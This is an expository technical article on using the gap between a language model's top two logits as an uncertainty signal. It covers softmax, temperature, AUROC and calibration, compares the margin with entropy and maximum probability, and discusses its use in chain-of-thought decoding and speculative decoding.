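# The gap between a language model's top two logits as an uncertainty signal

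## How a language model scores its next word, and what an uncertainty signal should predict

A large language model writes text by repeatedly choosing what comes next, giving every candidate a numerical score each time. People who build on these models often treat the gap between the two highest scores as a measure of confidence, with a wider gap meaning more certainty. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a Google developer guide, calls a small difference between the top two candidates a signal of ambiguity and suggests sending such cases to a human reviewer. This rule doesn't distinguish cases where the two candidates are rival answers from cases where they are two ways of giving the same answer.

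### From scores to text

The candidates are tokens: words, parts of words, digits, punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, work through the prompt "So long and thanks for" and, to keep the sums short, shrink the vocabulary to four tokens. (Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands and more.) The network gives each token a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

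probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5, so "all" gets a probability of 3.32 ÷ 7.5, or 0.44. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all four logits multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

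| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | at 0.1 | at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | −1.11 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | −1.91 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | −2.51 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability. It is zero for a token with probability 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Commercial services usually expose the log-probability but not the logit, and Google's returns it for up to 20 alternatives at each step. In Dong's example, a model labels the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" gets a log-probability of −0.0214, a probability of about 98%, and the runner-up, "Positive", gets −4.82, or less than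 1%.

Greedy decoding and sampling are two ways to pick a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "all", so it produces the same text every time. Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "all" about 44% of the time and "the" about 33%. Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, and that pure sampling too often picks rare tokens, which are individually improbable but together make up a sizeable share of the total probability.

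The usual compromise is temperature, a positive number by which the program divides every logit before applying softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution towards the greedy choice, and a temperature above 1 flattens it. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that dividing by the temperature never changes the order of the tokens. It does change the gaps between their logits. The gap of 0.3 between "all" and "the" becomes 3 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.03 at a temperature of 10, where all four tokens look nearly tied. Gaps are therefore comparable only at the same temperature.

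Once the model has written "all", the program adds it to the prompt and runs the network again. In the textbook's example, "the" now has a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or 0.34. The probability of an answer of any length is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as tokens are added, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give an answer with a probability of only 0.35. A common correction, which Lamb and colleagues also use, is to take the nth root for an answer of n tokens. In this case, the tenth root brings the figure back to 0.9.

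These probabilities belong to strings of tokens, and the calculation doesn't combine the probabilities of strings that mean the same thing. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer but have separate probabilities. A model that almost always answers ten cents could therefore give neither string a probability much above one half.

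### Three reasons for a near tie

Liang and colleagues point out that an uncertainty score has no true value to check it against. Of the 159 papers in their survey, 146 instead check the score against whether the answer is correct. A few use other targets, such as whether the answer is based on a document that the user supplied. So a signal is usually expected to be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong.

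A small gap between two tokens' logits can meet that requirement or fail it, depending on what caused the gap. The examples below are questions about the English Civil War, and they assume for simplicity that each name is a single token.

A model asked which side fought for the king might give "Royalists" a probability of 0.48 and "Cavaliers" 0.47. The uncertainty is about wording. Both names refer to the same side, so the answer is right with either token and a reviewer would have nothing to correct. Liang and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with a question of opinion put to a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the sampled answers shared one stance. This single example from a very small model shows that the pattern occurs but gives little evidence of how often.

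Suppose the model gives "Royalists" a probability of 0.48 and "Parliamentarians" 0.47 on the same question. Now the doubt is about which claim is true. One of the two is wrong, and choosing between them by coin toss would be nearly as accurate as taking the model's top choice. The rule of thumb is meant for this case, and a sensible system would decline to answer or look the matter up. But a model can also be wrong when its answers show no doubt. On a mathematics question from the same survey, the sampled answers agreed with one another and were all incorrect. The sign of uncertainty was in the network's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes the logits.

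If the request is instead "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," a model that knows the facts perfectly might again give "Royalists" 0.48 and "Parliamentarians" 0.47, but this time both answers are right. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) uses this request as an example and sets out the arithmetic. If a question has N equally good answers and the model spreads its probability evenly among them, each gets 1/N, and an uncertainty score based on the negative log-probability equals log N. The score therefore rises with the number of acceptable answers, even when the model's knowledge is complete.

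This case resembles doubt about wording, since in both the answer is right whichever token the model picks, but grouping answers by meaning resolves only the doubt about wording. "Royalists" and "Cavaliers" mean the same thing, so a method that recognised synonyms could add their probabilities and remove the tie. Royalists and Parliamentarians were enemies, so a method that groups correctly will keep them separate and still report a split.

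Goloburda and colleagues tested how much this matters. They took questions with several valid answers and wrote two versions of each, one with only one valid answer and one for which any one of several answers would do. After human annotators checked the rewrites, 539 questions of each type remained. The team ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models and scored them by the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how fast the quality of the remaining answers improves as one discards the most uncertain answers first. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. All 16 methods did worse on the questions with several valid answers. The score fell from 0.580 to 0.417 for the probability of the answer string and from 0.611 to 0.262 for asking the model to state its own confidence. It fell from 0.589 to 0.429 for semantic entropy, which measures spread over the meanings of sampled answers,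 as one would expect if the valid answers differ in meaning.

The models answered both types of question about equally well, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. The experiment covered only short factual answers and left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The effect could well be larger or smaller in those models. The 1/N argument depends only on how evenly a model spreads its probability, not on the kind of model.

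The study also included questions with some essential detail removed, so that nobody could answer them without asking for clarification. These questions mostly did not produce ties between the possible readings. The models almost never asked what the user meant. Instead, they picked one reading and answered it with apparent confidence, and their uncertainty scores were lower than on questions they got wrong. An unclear question is therefore unlikely to explain a near tie, but it is a good reason to distrust a wide gap.

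Researchers traditionally divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise that no further data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which more data could reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that this division is a modelling convention, since the same variation can fall on either side depending on the model and features chosen. The division is even harder to apply to language because, as Liang and colleagues note, the difference between two phrasings of one answer changes type depending on whether one counts strings or meanings. Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, argue for a finer scheme that starts from the linguistic sources of uncertainty. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) gives separate uncertainty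 scores for the input, the model's knowledge and the decoding step. None of these schemes makes exactly the distinction needed to interpret a near tie.

When two tokens score almost equally, the choice may be between wordings, between claims of which at most one is true, or between answers that are all acceptable. The numbers are identical in all three Civil War examples, so the two scores cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

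### How to test a signal

The standard test of an uncertainty signal is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of right answers that score above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers that do, for every possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

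Suppose a model answers five questions, and the signal is the probability of the answer it wrote.

| Answer | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.80 | yes |
| C | 0.70 | no |
| D | 0.50 | yes |
| E | 0.40 | no |

Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. A and B each outscore both C and E, which gives four pairs in the correct order. D outscores E but not C. Five of the six pairs are in order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

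Someone must first decide which answers count as correct, and that decision can reintroduce the problem of wording. If the reference answer is "20" and the marker requires an exact match, "twenty" is marked as an error. Software that compares meanings doesn't fully solve this. Lamb and colleagues report that standard tools for this often fail to match "20" with "twenty", so they had to convert number words to digits first.

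AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas calibration concerns their values. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by score and averages the absolute difference between each bin's average score and its share of right answers, weighted by bin size. Five answers are too few for several bins, but with a single bin the average score is 0.67 and the share correct is 0.60, so the error is 0.07.

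Dividing all five scores by ten keeps their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the average score falls to 0.067 and the calibration error rises to 0.53. Giving every answer a score of 0.60 reduces the calibration error to zero, but the AUROC is then 0.5 and the signal is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In a two-answer example from Lamb and colleagues, the model scores a wrong answer 0.9 and a right one 0.99, so its ranking is perfect even though it is badly overconfident.

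Ranking is the natural test for a gap between logits, because the gap has no upper limit and is not a probability. A gap of 3 cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated until someone converts it to a scale from 0 to 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC, a ranking measure, for a similar reason. The signals in that study (the model's stated confidence and the agreement among its samples) may rank answers well even if their scale is wrong. Liang and colleagues found 146 papers that test against correctness, and 81 of them report only ranking measures.

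A ranking measure such as AUROC doesn't show why a correct answer received a low score. Suppose the model was asked to name one faction and gave answer D, "Royalists", while the other half of the probability went to "Parliamentarians". Both answers are correct, so the model had nothing to be unsure of, yet D's low score accounts for the only pair the signal ranks wrongly. The AUROC would be the same 0.83 if the question had been about the king's side and the other half had gone to "Cavaliers", or if the other half had gone to a wrong answer that the model only narrowly avoided.

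## The margin defined, and how it differs from maximum probability and entropy

The gap between the top two tokens is commonly measured in logits or in probabilities. Papers often call either measure "the margin", but the two can rank the same cases in opposite orders.

### Two gaps between the same two tokens

At a given position, let z₁ and z₂ be the highest and second-highest logits, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the corresponding tokens.

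logit margin = z₁ − z₂

probability gap = p₁ − p₂

Softmax connects them. If Z stands for the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary, then p₁ = exp(z₁) ÷ Z, and taking logarithms gives log p₁ = z₁ − log Z. In the same way, log p₂ = z₂ − log Z. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels log Z:

log p₁ − log p₂ = z₁ − z₂

Anyone with the top two log-probabilities can therefore compute the logit margin, even if the service hides its logits. In the textbook example, "all" and "the" have logits of 1.2 and 0.9 and log-probabilities of −0.81 and −1.11, and both pairs differ by 0.3. The margin also equals log(p₁ ÷ p₂), so it measures how many times as probable the top token is as the runner-up. A margin of 0 means the two are equally probable, 0.69 means the top token is about twice as probable, and 3 means it is about twenty times as probable.

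Adding a constant c to every logit does not change the margin, because (z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂. Dividing every logit by a temperature T divides the margin by T, because z₁/T − z₂/T = (z₁ − z₂)/T.

Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the probability gap unchanged, but temperature affects the gap less predictably than it affects the logit margin. For example, at a temperature of 1, the gap is 0.20 at a position where two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and 0.19 at a position where one token has 0.20 and eighty others have 0.01 each. At a temperature of 0.5, the gaps become 0.38 and 0.83, so their order reverses. The logit margins both double, from 0.41 to 0.81 and from 3.0 to 6.0, so their order stays the same. For a fixed text, changing the temperature can therefore alter the AUROC of the probability gap but not that of the logit margin.

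These identities assume exact arithmetic, but computers store logits with limited precision, and the rounding is coarser for larger numbers. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives the example of one logit at 128.5 and ten at 128. If 128.5 rounds to 128, the top token's probability falls from 0.142 to 0.091, and the margin of 0.5 becomes an exact tie. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A true margin of 0.02 between two logits in that range comes out as either 0 or 0.125, so some reported ties may be due only to rounding.

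With m for the logit margin, a little algebra gives a formula for the probability gap:

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ + p₂) × tanh(m ÷ 2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is 0 at a tie and approaches 1 as the margin grows. A probability gap can therefore be small because the two tokens are nearly tied or because both are improbable. For example, probabilities of 0.48 and 0.47 have the same gap as probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, but the logit margin is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.41 for the second. The tokens in the first pair are almost equally likely. In the second pair, the top token is 1.5 times as probable as the runner-up, but the two together have only 5% of the probability.

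The top token's probability is at least as large as the gap between the top two probabilities, so a gap of 0.9 guarantees a top probability of at least 0.9. The logit margin guarantees very little about the top probability. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a margin of 3 is compatible with a top probability as high as 0.95 or, if all the other tokens tie for second place, as low as 0.0004.

### Origin in active learning

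The margin comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples a person should label next so that a model can learn from as few labels as possible. Settles and Craven (2008), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Strategies for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, credit it to Scheffer and colleagues, who proposed it in 2001 for extracting information from documents.

In this kind of task the model labels every word. In "ACME Inc. offices in Chicago", for example, it should mark "ACME Inc." as an organisation, "Chicago" as a location and the remaining words as neither. The model assigns a probability to each complete labelling of a sentence. For each sentence, the program subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest, which gives a probability gap between whole sequences. It then selects the sentence with the smallest gap for a person to label.

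Reading a small gap as doubt made sense in that setting because the labels exclude one another. "Chicago" can't be both a location and not a location, so if two labellings nearly tie, at least one of them is wrong. A language model's top two tokens can both be right, since "Royalists" and "Cavaliers" are separate tokens for the same side in the English Civil War.

The move from whole sequences to single tokens also changed what the gap compares. Settles and Craven could find the two best labellings of a whole sequence with an efficient search. A token-level margin compares only candidates for the next token, and the second-ranked candidate may lead to a more probable sequence. For example, if the top candidate has a probability of 0.48 and its best continuation has a probability of 0.5, the full sequence has a probability of 0.24. If the second-ranked candidate has a probability of 0.47 and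 its best continuation 0.9, its sequence has a probability of about 0.42.

### Maximum probability and entropy

Settles and Craven compare the margin with two other measures. One is least confidence, which is 1 minus the probability of the most likely labelling. Its counterpart for a language model is maximum probability, p₁, which does not depend on how the rest of the probability is distributed.

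The other is entropy, which takes in every candidate:

token entropy = −Σ p × log p, summed over the whole vocabulary

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and log N when N tokens share it equally. Its exponential gives an effective number of candidates, so 0.86 nats corresponds to about 2.4 equally likely tokens and 4.0 nats to about 55.

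If there are only two candidates, p₁ determines p₂, so the margin, maximum probability and entropy all rank cases by uncertainty in the same order. With three or more candidates, the rankings can differ.

| Probabilities | Maximum probability | Probability gap | Logit margin | Token entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| 0.20, then eighty tokens at 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
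| 0.03, 0.02, then ninety-five tokens at 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 4.6 |

The gap between the top two tokens, whether in logits or probabilities, is larger when one token has probability 0.20 and eighty have 0.01 each than when two tokens have 0.48 and 0.47. The model therefore appears more certain in the first case by the margin, but more certain in the second by maximum probability and entropy. If the probabilities are accurate and only one token is right, the top choice is right 20% of the time in the first case and 48% in the second, so the margin ranks the two cases in the wrong order for predicting whether that choice is correct.

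The margin measures how much a rival's logit would have to rise to displace the top token. In the close contest, a rise of just over 0.02 in the runner-up's logit changes the greedy choice, while in the flat distribution some rival's logit would have to rise by 3. A wide margin means that small disturbances won't change the model's choice, but that choice may still be a poor one.

Entropy and maximum probability, like the margin, count synonyms as separate answers, so switching to either one doesn't remove the problem of wording. If "Royalists" has a probability of 0.48 and "Cavaliers" has 0.47, adding them together would cut the entropy from 0.86 to 0.20 nats and raise the maximum probability from 0.48 to 0.95.

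Settles and Craven also describe an entropy computed over only the N best labellings, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. They call it equivalent to the margin when N is 2. This holds for the logit margin m, because the rescaled top probability is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m)), which depends only on m. However, they define the margin as the probability gap, for which the equivalence is not exact. The pairs 0.48/0.47 and 0.03/0.02 have the same gap, but their two-way entropies are 0.693 and 0.673.

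When a service returns only the top few log-probabilities, the margin is still exact but entropy becomes a lower bound, according to the source code of Scorio, a software library for scoring a model's answers. The error in entropy can be large. For the distribution with one token at 0.20 and eighty at 0.01, rescaling the top 20 probabilities to sum to 1 gives an entropy of 2.1 nats instead of 4.0, while the margin is 3.0 either way.

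### Restricting the comparison to labels

When a model classifies text, a program can ignore every token that isn't a valid label. *LLM Confidence Evaluation Measures in Zero-Shot CSS Classification* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2024) defines a confidence score as the highest log-probability among the label tokens minus the second-highest, which is a logit margin within the label set. On tasks from computational social science, such as detecting a writer's stance, this score identified wrong labels better on average than the top token's probability did.

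*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) also restricts the comparison to labels, but it rescales their probabilities to add up to one before taking the probability gap. For example, if the only labels are A at 0.03 and B at 0.02, rescaling changes them to 0.60 and 0.40, and the gap grows from 0.01 to 0.20. The logit margin remains 0.41 because rescaling multiplies both probabilities by the same factor.

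Either method hides the 95% of the probability that lay outside the labels. This is harmless if the model was only going to begin with "The answer is", but it loses useful information if the model was about to write that the question had no answer.

### From tokens to a whole answer

A free-form answer has a margin at every position, and someone has to decide how to combine them. UQLM, a Python library for detecting false statements in model output, takes the average. CVS Health's *Probability Margin*, a page of the library's documentation, gives the formula for an answer of L tokens:

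PM = (1 ÷ L) × Σ (p₁ − p₂), summed over positions 1 to L

The result lies between 0 and 1. UQLM's overview page, *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, credits the scorer to Farr and colleagues, but their confidence score is a different quantity. It uses log-probabilities, compares only label tokens and does not average over an answer.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) calls the same average the vocabulary gap, and *Learn More with Less* (2026) calls it the Margin Score. The text of the second paper mistakenly links a larger score to greater uncertainty, when a larger score indicates less.

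CVS Health's documentation describes p₁ as the probability of the selected token. That is true for greedy decoding, but sampling can select a token other than the most probable one. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and the second is sampled, the position still contributes 0.85 to the sum. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) compares the average gap with several other scores, including minimum token probability, which is the probability of the least likely token in the response. In this example, that score would be at most 0.05, reflecting the unlikely choice.

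Averaging also discards the position of a near tie. In a five-token answer to the Civil War question, the near tie could fall on the name or on the opening word, where the model could equally well have begun with "It".

| Token | Probability gap, tie on the name | Probability gap, tie on the opening word |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| answer | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| is | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Royalists | 0.01 | 0.90 |
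| . | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Answer token only | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The mean is the same in both versions, and it looks fairly reassuring even when the top two candidates for the name are nearly tied. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a near tie at one decisive word can lower the mean by no more than 0.001. The minimum drops when there is a near tie on the name, but it drops just as much when there is one between harmless openings. Long answers contain many such harmless choices, so their minimum will tend to be low regardless of whether the model has learned the relevant facts.

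Scoring only the answer token separates the two versions. Chain-of-thought decoding, which chooses among several lines of reasoning, uses margins this way. The program has to locate the answer, which is easy for a label or a final number and much harder for an essay.

The margin at the answer is also harder to interpret when a model writes out its working, because each probability depends on the text before it. Once the working has reached "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly give 42 as the answer, whether or not the working was sound. The margin is then wide at the answer, and any uncertainty appears earlier in the response. One score in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* uses an earlier part of the response, averaging the entropy of the first 20 tokens.

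Logit margins have no upper limit, so one token with a very large margin can hide a near tie in the average. For example, margins of 0.02 and 20 average about 10. Scorio offers both versions of the gap and uses the mean by default, with the minimum or maximum as alternatives.

### A ratio from adversarial attacks

Another variant comes from research on attacking image classifiers. An adversarial attack searches for a tiny change to an input that makes the classifier give the wrong label, and the search needs a number to push up or down. Croce and Hein proposed the Difference of Logits Ratio in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). For an input that the classifier gets right, and leaving out a minus sign, it is:

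ratio = (z₁ − z₂) ÷ (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₃ is the third-highest logit. A constant added to every logit cancels within each difference, and a temperature cancels between the numerator and denominator. Unlike the ordinary margin, the ratio always lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change with temperature.

However, as a measure of uncertainty, the ratio can give a three-way near tie the same score as complete confidence. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a ratio of 1, the highest possible value. Probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 also give 1, because the second and third tokens are equally likely and so the two differences are equal. The ratio suits its original purpose, which is to find inputs where two labels are much more probable than the rest.

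In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the ratio to estimate how consistent human readers would find a model's repeated answers. Their version also includes the fourth logit, as does the form Croce and Hein use for attacks aimed at a particular wrong label, where the denominator is z₁ − (z₃ + z₄) ÷ 2. Wu and colleagues' printed formula has a misplaced bracket and halves all of z₁ − (z₃ + z₄), so adding a constant to every logit would change the result. For each answer, they took the maximum, minimum, mean and sum of the ratio over all tokens. The sum grows with the length of the answer, much as a product of probabilities shrinks.

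### Whether normalising discards evidence

The probabilities alone are enough to compute both gaps, as well as maximum probability and entropy. Ma and colleagues, who proposed the method LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty) in 2025, argue that relying only on probabilities is a mistake because converting logits into probabilities discards the strength of the evidence behind them.

Ma and colleagues consider questions with several right answers. If the training data answers a request for the name of a US president sometimes with "Barack" and sometimes with "George", each example raises the probability of one name and lowers that of the other, since probabilities must add up to one. Neither name ends up with a high probability, even though the training data contains plenty of support for both. A model with no knowledge of the subject might produce an equally flat distribution. Ma and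 colleagues expect the raw logits to differ between the two cases, being high where the training data gave strong support and low where it gave little.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adopts this idea. The program keeps the K highest logits at a position and replaces any negative ones with zero. It then treats each as an amount of evidence in a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Their sum is the total evidence. Two leading tokens with logits of 20 and 20 have a total of 40, and two with logits of 5 and 5 have a total of 10. The margin is zero in both cases, but the total would distinguish a choice between good answers from ignorance.

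However, standard training gives the total no fixed meaning. Each logit equals its token's log-probability plus log Z, so softmax discards one number per position, log Z, which reflects the overall level of the logits. LogTokU's claim therefore depends on whether that number carries information about evidence. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the token that came next. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) explains why raising every logit by the same amount leaves this loss unchanged. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 for the correct token, so the slopes sum to 1 − 1 = 0 over the whole vocabulary. Minimising cross-entropy therefore favours no particular overall level of the logits.

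Other parts of the training recipe affect the level instead. One is z-loss, a penalty proportional to the square of log Z that developers add to keep training stable. If it brought log Z to zero, every logit would equal its token's log-probability and contain no extra information. Log-probabilities are never positive, so LogTokU's rule for negative logits would then assign zero evidence to every token. Kim replaces the target of zero with log V, where V is the vocabulary size. For 50,000 tokens, log V is about 10.8, so a model that met this target would have logits about 10.8 higher than a model with the same probabilities and a log Z of zero.

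Stollenwerk and colleagues propose a different stabiliser, which shifts the vectors the model uses to compute its logits so that the vectors average zero. This makes the mean logit zero at every position without changing the probabilities, the loss or the gradients. Softmax then loses no information, because subtracting the mean log-probability from each token's log-probability recovers the logits.

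The overall level of the logits could still correlate usefully with uncertainty within a particular model. Without centring, the mean logit depends on the network's hidden state, so it can vary from one position to the next and might be higher on familiar subjects. Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on six Llama models with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It beat entropy on all six, by 0.02 to 0.07 in AUROC. But their score also uses the relative sizes of the logits, so the result doesn't show that the overall level was responsible. The case is weaker still in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, where the logits of the model of interest are hidden, so they are taken from a stand-in model and their level reflects how that model was trained.

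A direct test would be to add the same random constant to all the logits at a position, using a different constant for each position, and recompute LogTokU's score. This would leave every probability and margin unchanged, so any drop in AUROC would measure how much the method had gained from the logits' overall level.

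## What the margin is used for

Programs use the margin to choose between answers, to speed up generation and to decide when a question needs a larger model. They don't handle a near tie the same way in every use.

### Choosing among lines of reasoning

A model often gets a mathematics question right only if it first writes out its working, known as a chain of thought. People usually ask for this working in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) got it without asking, by changing only how the program picks tokens. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, takes the ten most probable first tokens and continues greedily from each to a complete response. The program then finds the final answer in each response, averages the gap between the top two token probabilities over the tokens of that answer, and keeps the response with the largest average.

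One of their questions asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second one costs only 60% of that. Google's PaLM-2 Large, decoding greedily, immediately answered "$60.00", with a gap of 0.029. When it started from the tenth-ranked first token instead, its response began "We can calculate", worked through the sum and reached the correct answer of $64, with a gap of 0.994.

Wang and Zhou compared several ways of choosing a response on the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on a "year parity" task of determining whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

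| Method | GSM8K, first 100 | Year parity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Ten responses, keep the most probable | 37% | 55% |
| Ten responses, keep the most probable after correcting for length | 51% | 57% |
| Ten responses, keep the one with the largest gap at the answer | 72% | 95% |

The method treats a small gap at the answer as a sign that the model guessed. This makes sense for year parity, where a model that hasn't recalled the year can only guess between "even" and "odd". A wide gap is weaker evidence that the answer is correct, because even faulty working makes the answer it leads to very probable. On the 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the responses with the largest gap contained working, so the gap may have helped mostly by identifying responses that contained any reasoning at all.

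Wang and Zhou prefer the gap to maximum probability because maximum probability did slightly worse at the answer tokens, though they give no figures. The small difference suggests that most of the improvement in the table came from scoring only the answer tokens. Wang and Zhou also consider entropy inaccurate, because vocabularies are large and programs often truncate them. That objection doesn't apply if the program has all the logits.

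Prompting the model to reason still worked better than chain-of-thought decoding alone. On the full GSM8K test, PaLM-2 Large scored 34.8% with greedy decoding, 63.2% with chain-of-thought decoding, 75.1% with a prompt that asked for reasoning, and 78.6% with the prompt and chain-of-thought decoding combined. Another variant adds up the gaps of all responses that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the largest total. With the prompt, this variant scored 87.0%, compared with 85.3% for a majority vote over ten sampled answers. Wang and Zhou warn that the gap could be less precise for open-ended answers. All their tasks have a short final answer that a program can locate, for example by taking the last number.

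*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) later used the same score as a training signal. A model generates ten responses per question by chain-of-thought decoding, and the method ranks them by the gap at the answer, with larger gaps ranked higher. It trains a second model to predict these rankings, then trains the first to produce responses that the second scores highly. No one has to supply correct answers, and the trained model needs to generate only one response per question.

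The gains were uneven. A version of Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 53.7% to 58.6% accuracy on GSM8K but fell from 79.4% to 78.1% on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set. Its calibration error on GSM8K only fell from 42.9% to 41.9%, so it remained badly overconfident. Phi-2, a small model, improved from 54.5% to 61.1% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense, and its calibration error fell from 25.1% to 19.6%.

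Van Niekerk and colleagues explain their preference for the gap over the top probability with the example of a token that looks safe at a probability of 0.6 but has a runner-up at 0.55. This can't occur, because the two probabilities add up to more than 1. If the top token has 0.6, the runner-up has at most 0.4 and the gap is at least 0.2. In general, the probability gap is at least 2p₁ − 1, where p₁ is the top probability. Two tokens can therefore tie only if neither has more than half the probability, so the top probability already gives some warning of a near tie.

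Other methods use the gap between logits to decide how many answers to sample for each question.

### Accepting a drafted runner-up

*A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens in a row and a large model checks them. The large model computes its own probabilities at all the drafted positions in a single pass, which is much faster than generating those tokens one at a time. The program keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check, replaces that token and discards the rest.

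Under greedy decoding, the check accepts a drafted token only if it is the large model's top choice. Under sampling, the standard check accepts each token with a probability chosen so that the output follows the large model's distribution exactly. In both cases, an early rejection wastes most of the small model's work on that draft.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, argue that many of these rejections achieve nothing, because the large model hardly prefers its top token to the one in the draft. Their rule accepts a drafted token if it is the large model's top choice, and also accepts the runner-up if

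logit ratio = z₂ ÷ z₁ > 0.9

The program treats a small margin as a sign that either token is acceptable. In one example, the large model ranks "nice" first and "lovely" second, and the ratio of the second score to the first is 0.911, so the program keeps a drafted "lovely". It rejects a drafted "work" when "work" ranks second to "walk" with a ratio of 0.728.

The ratio differs from the logit margin m. Since z₂ = z₁ − m, the condition is equivalent to m < 0.1 × z₁, so the permitted margin grows with the top logit. At a top logit of 20, MARS accepts a runner-up up to 2 logits behind, so the top token can be about seven times as probable. At 30, it can be about twenty times as probable. MARS therefore treats many pairs of tokens as ties even though their probabilities are far apart. Song and colleagues plot accepted tokens across the full range of probability ratios and consider this an advantage,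 arguing that softmax exaggerates differences between large logits.

That defence is doubtful, because adding a constant to every logit changes the ratio but not the probabilities. The textbook logits of 1.2 for "all" and 0.9 for "the" have a ratio of 0.75 and fail the test. Adding 5 to each raises the ratio to 0.95, which passes, although the model's predictions are the same. In a model whose training had pushed log Z to zero, no logit would be positive, the ratio would never fall below 1, and the program would accept every drafted runner-up. Song and colleagues checked that top logits are positive in Qwen3-8B, so the rule is at least well defined there, but a cut-off of 0.9 could still be stricter in one model than in another.

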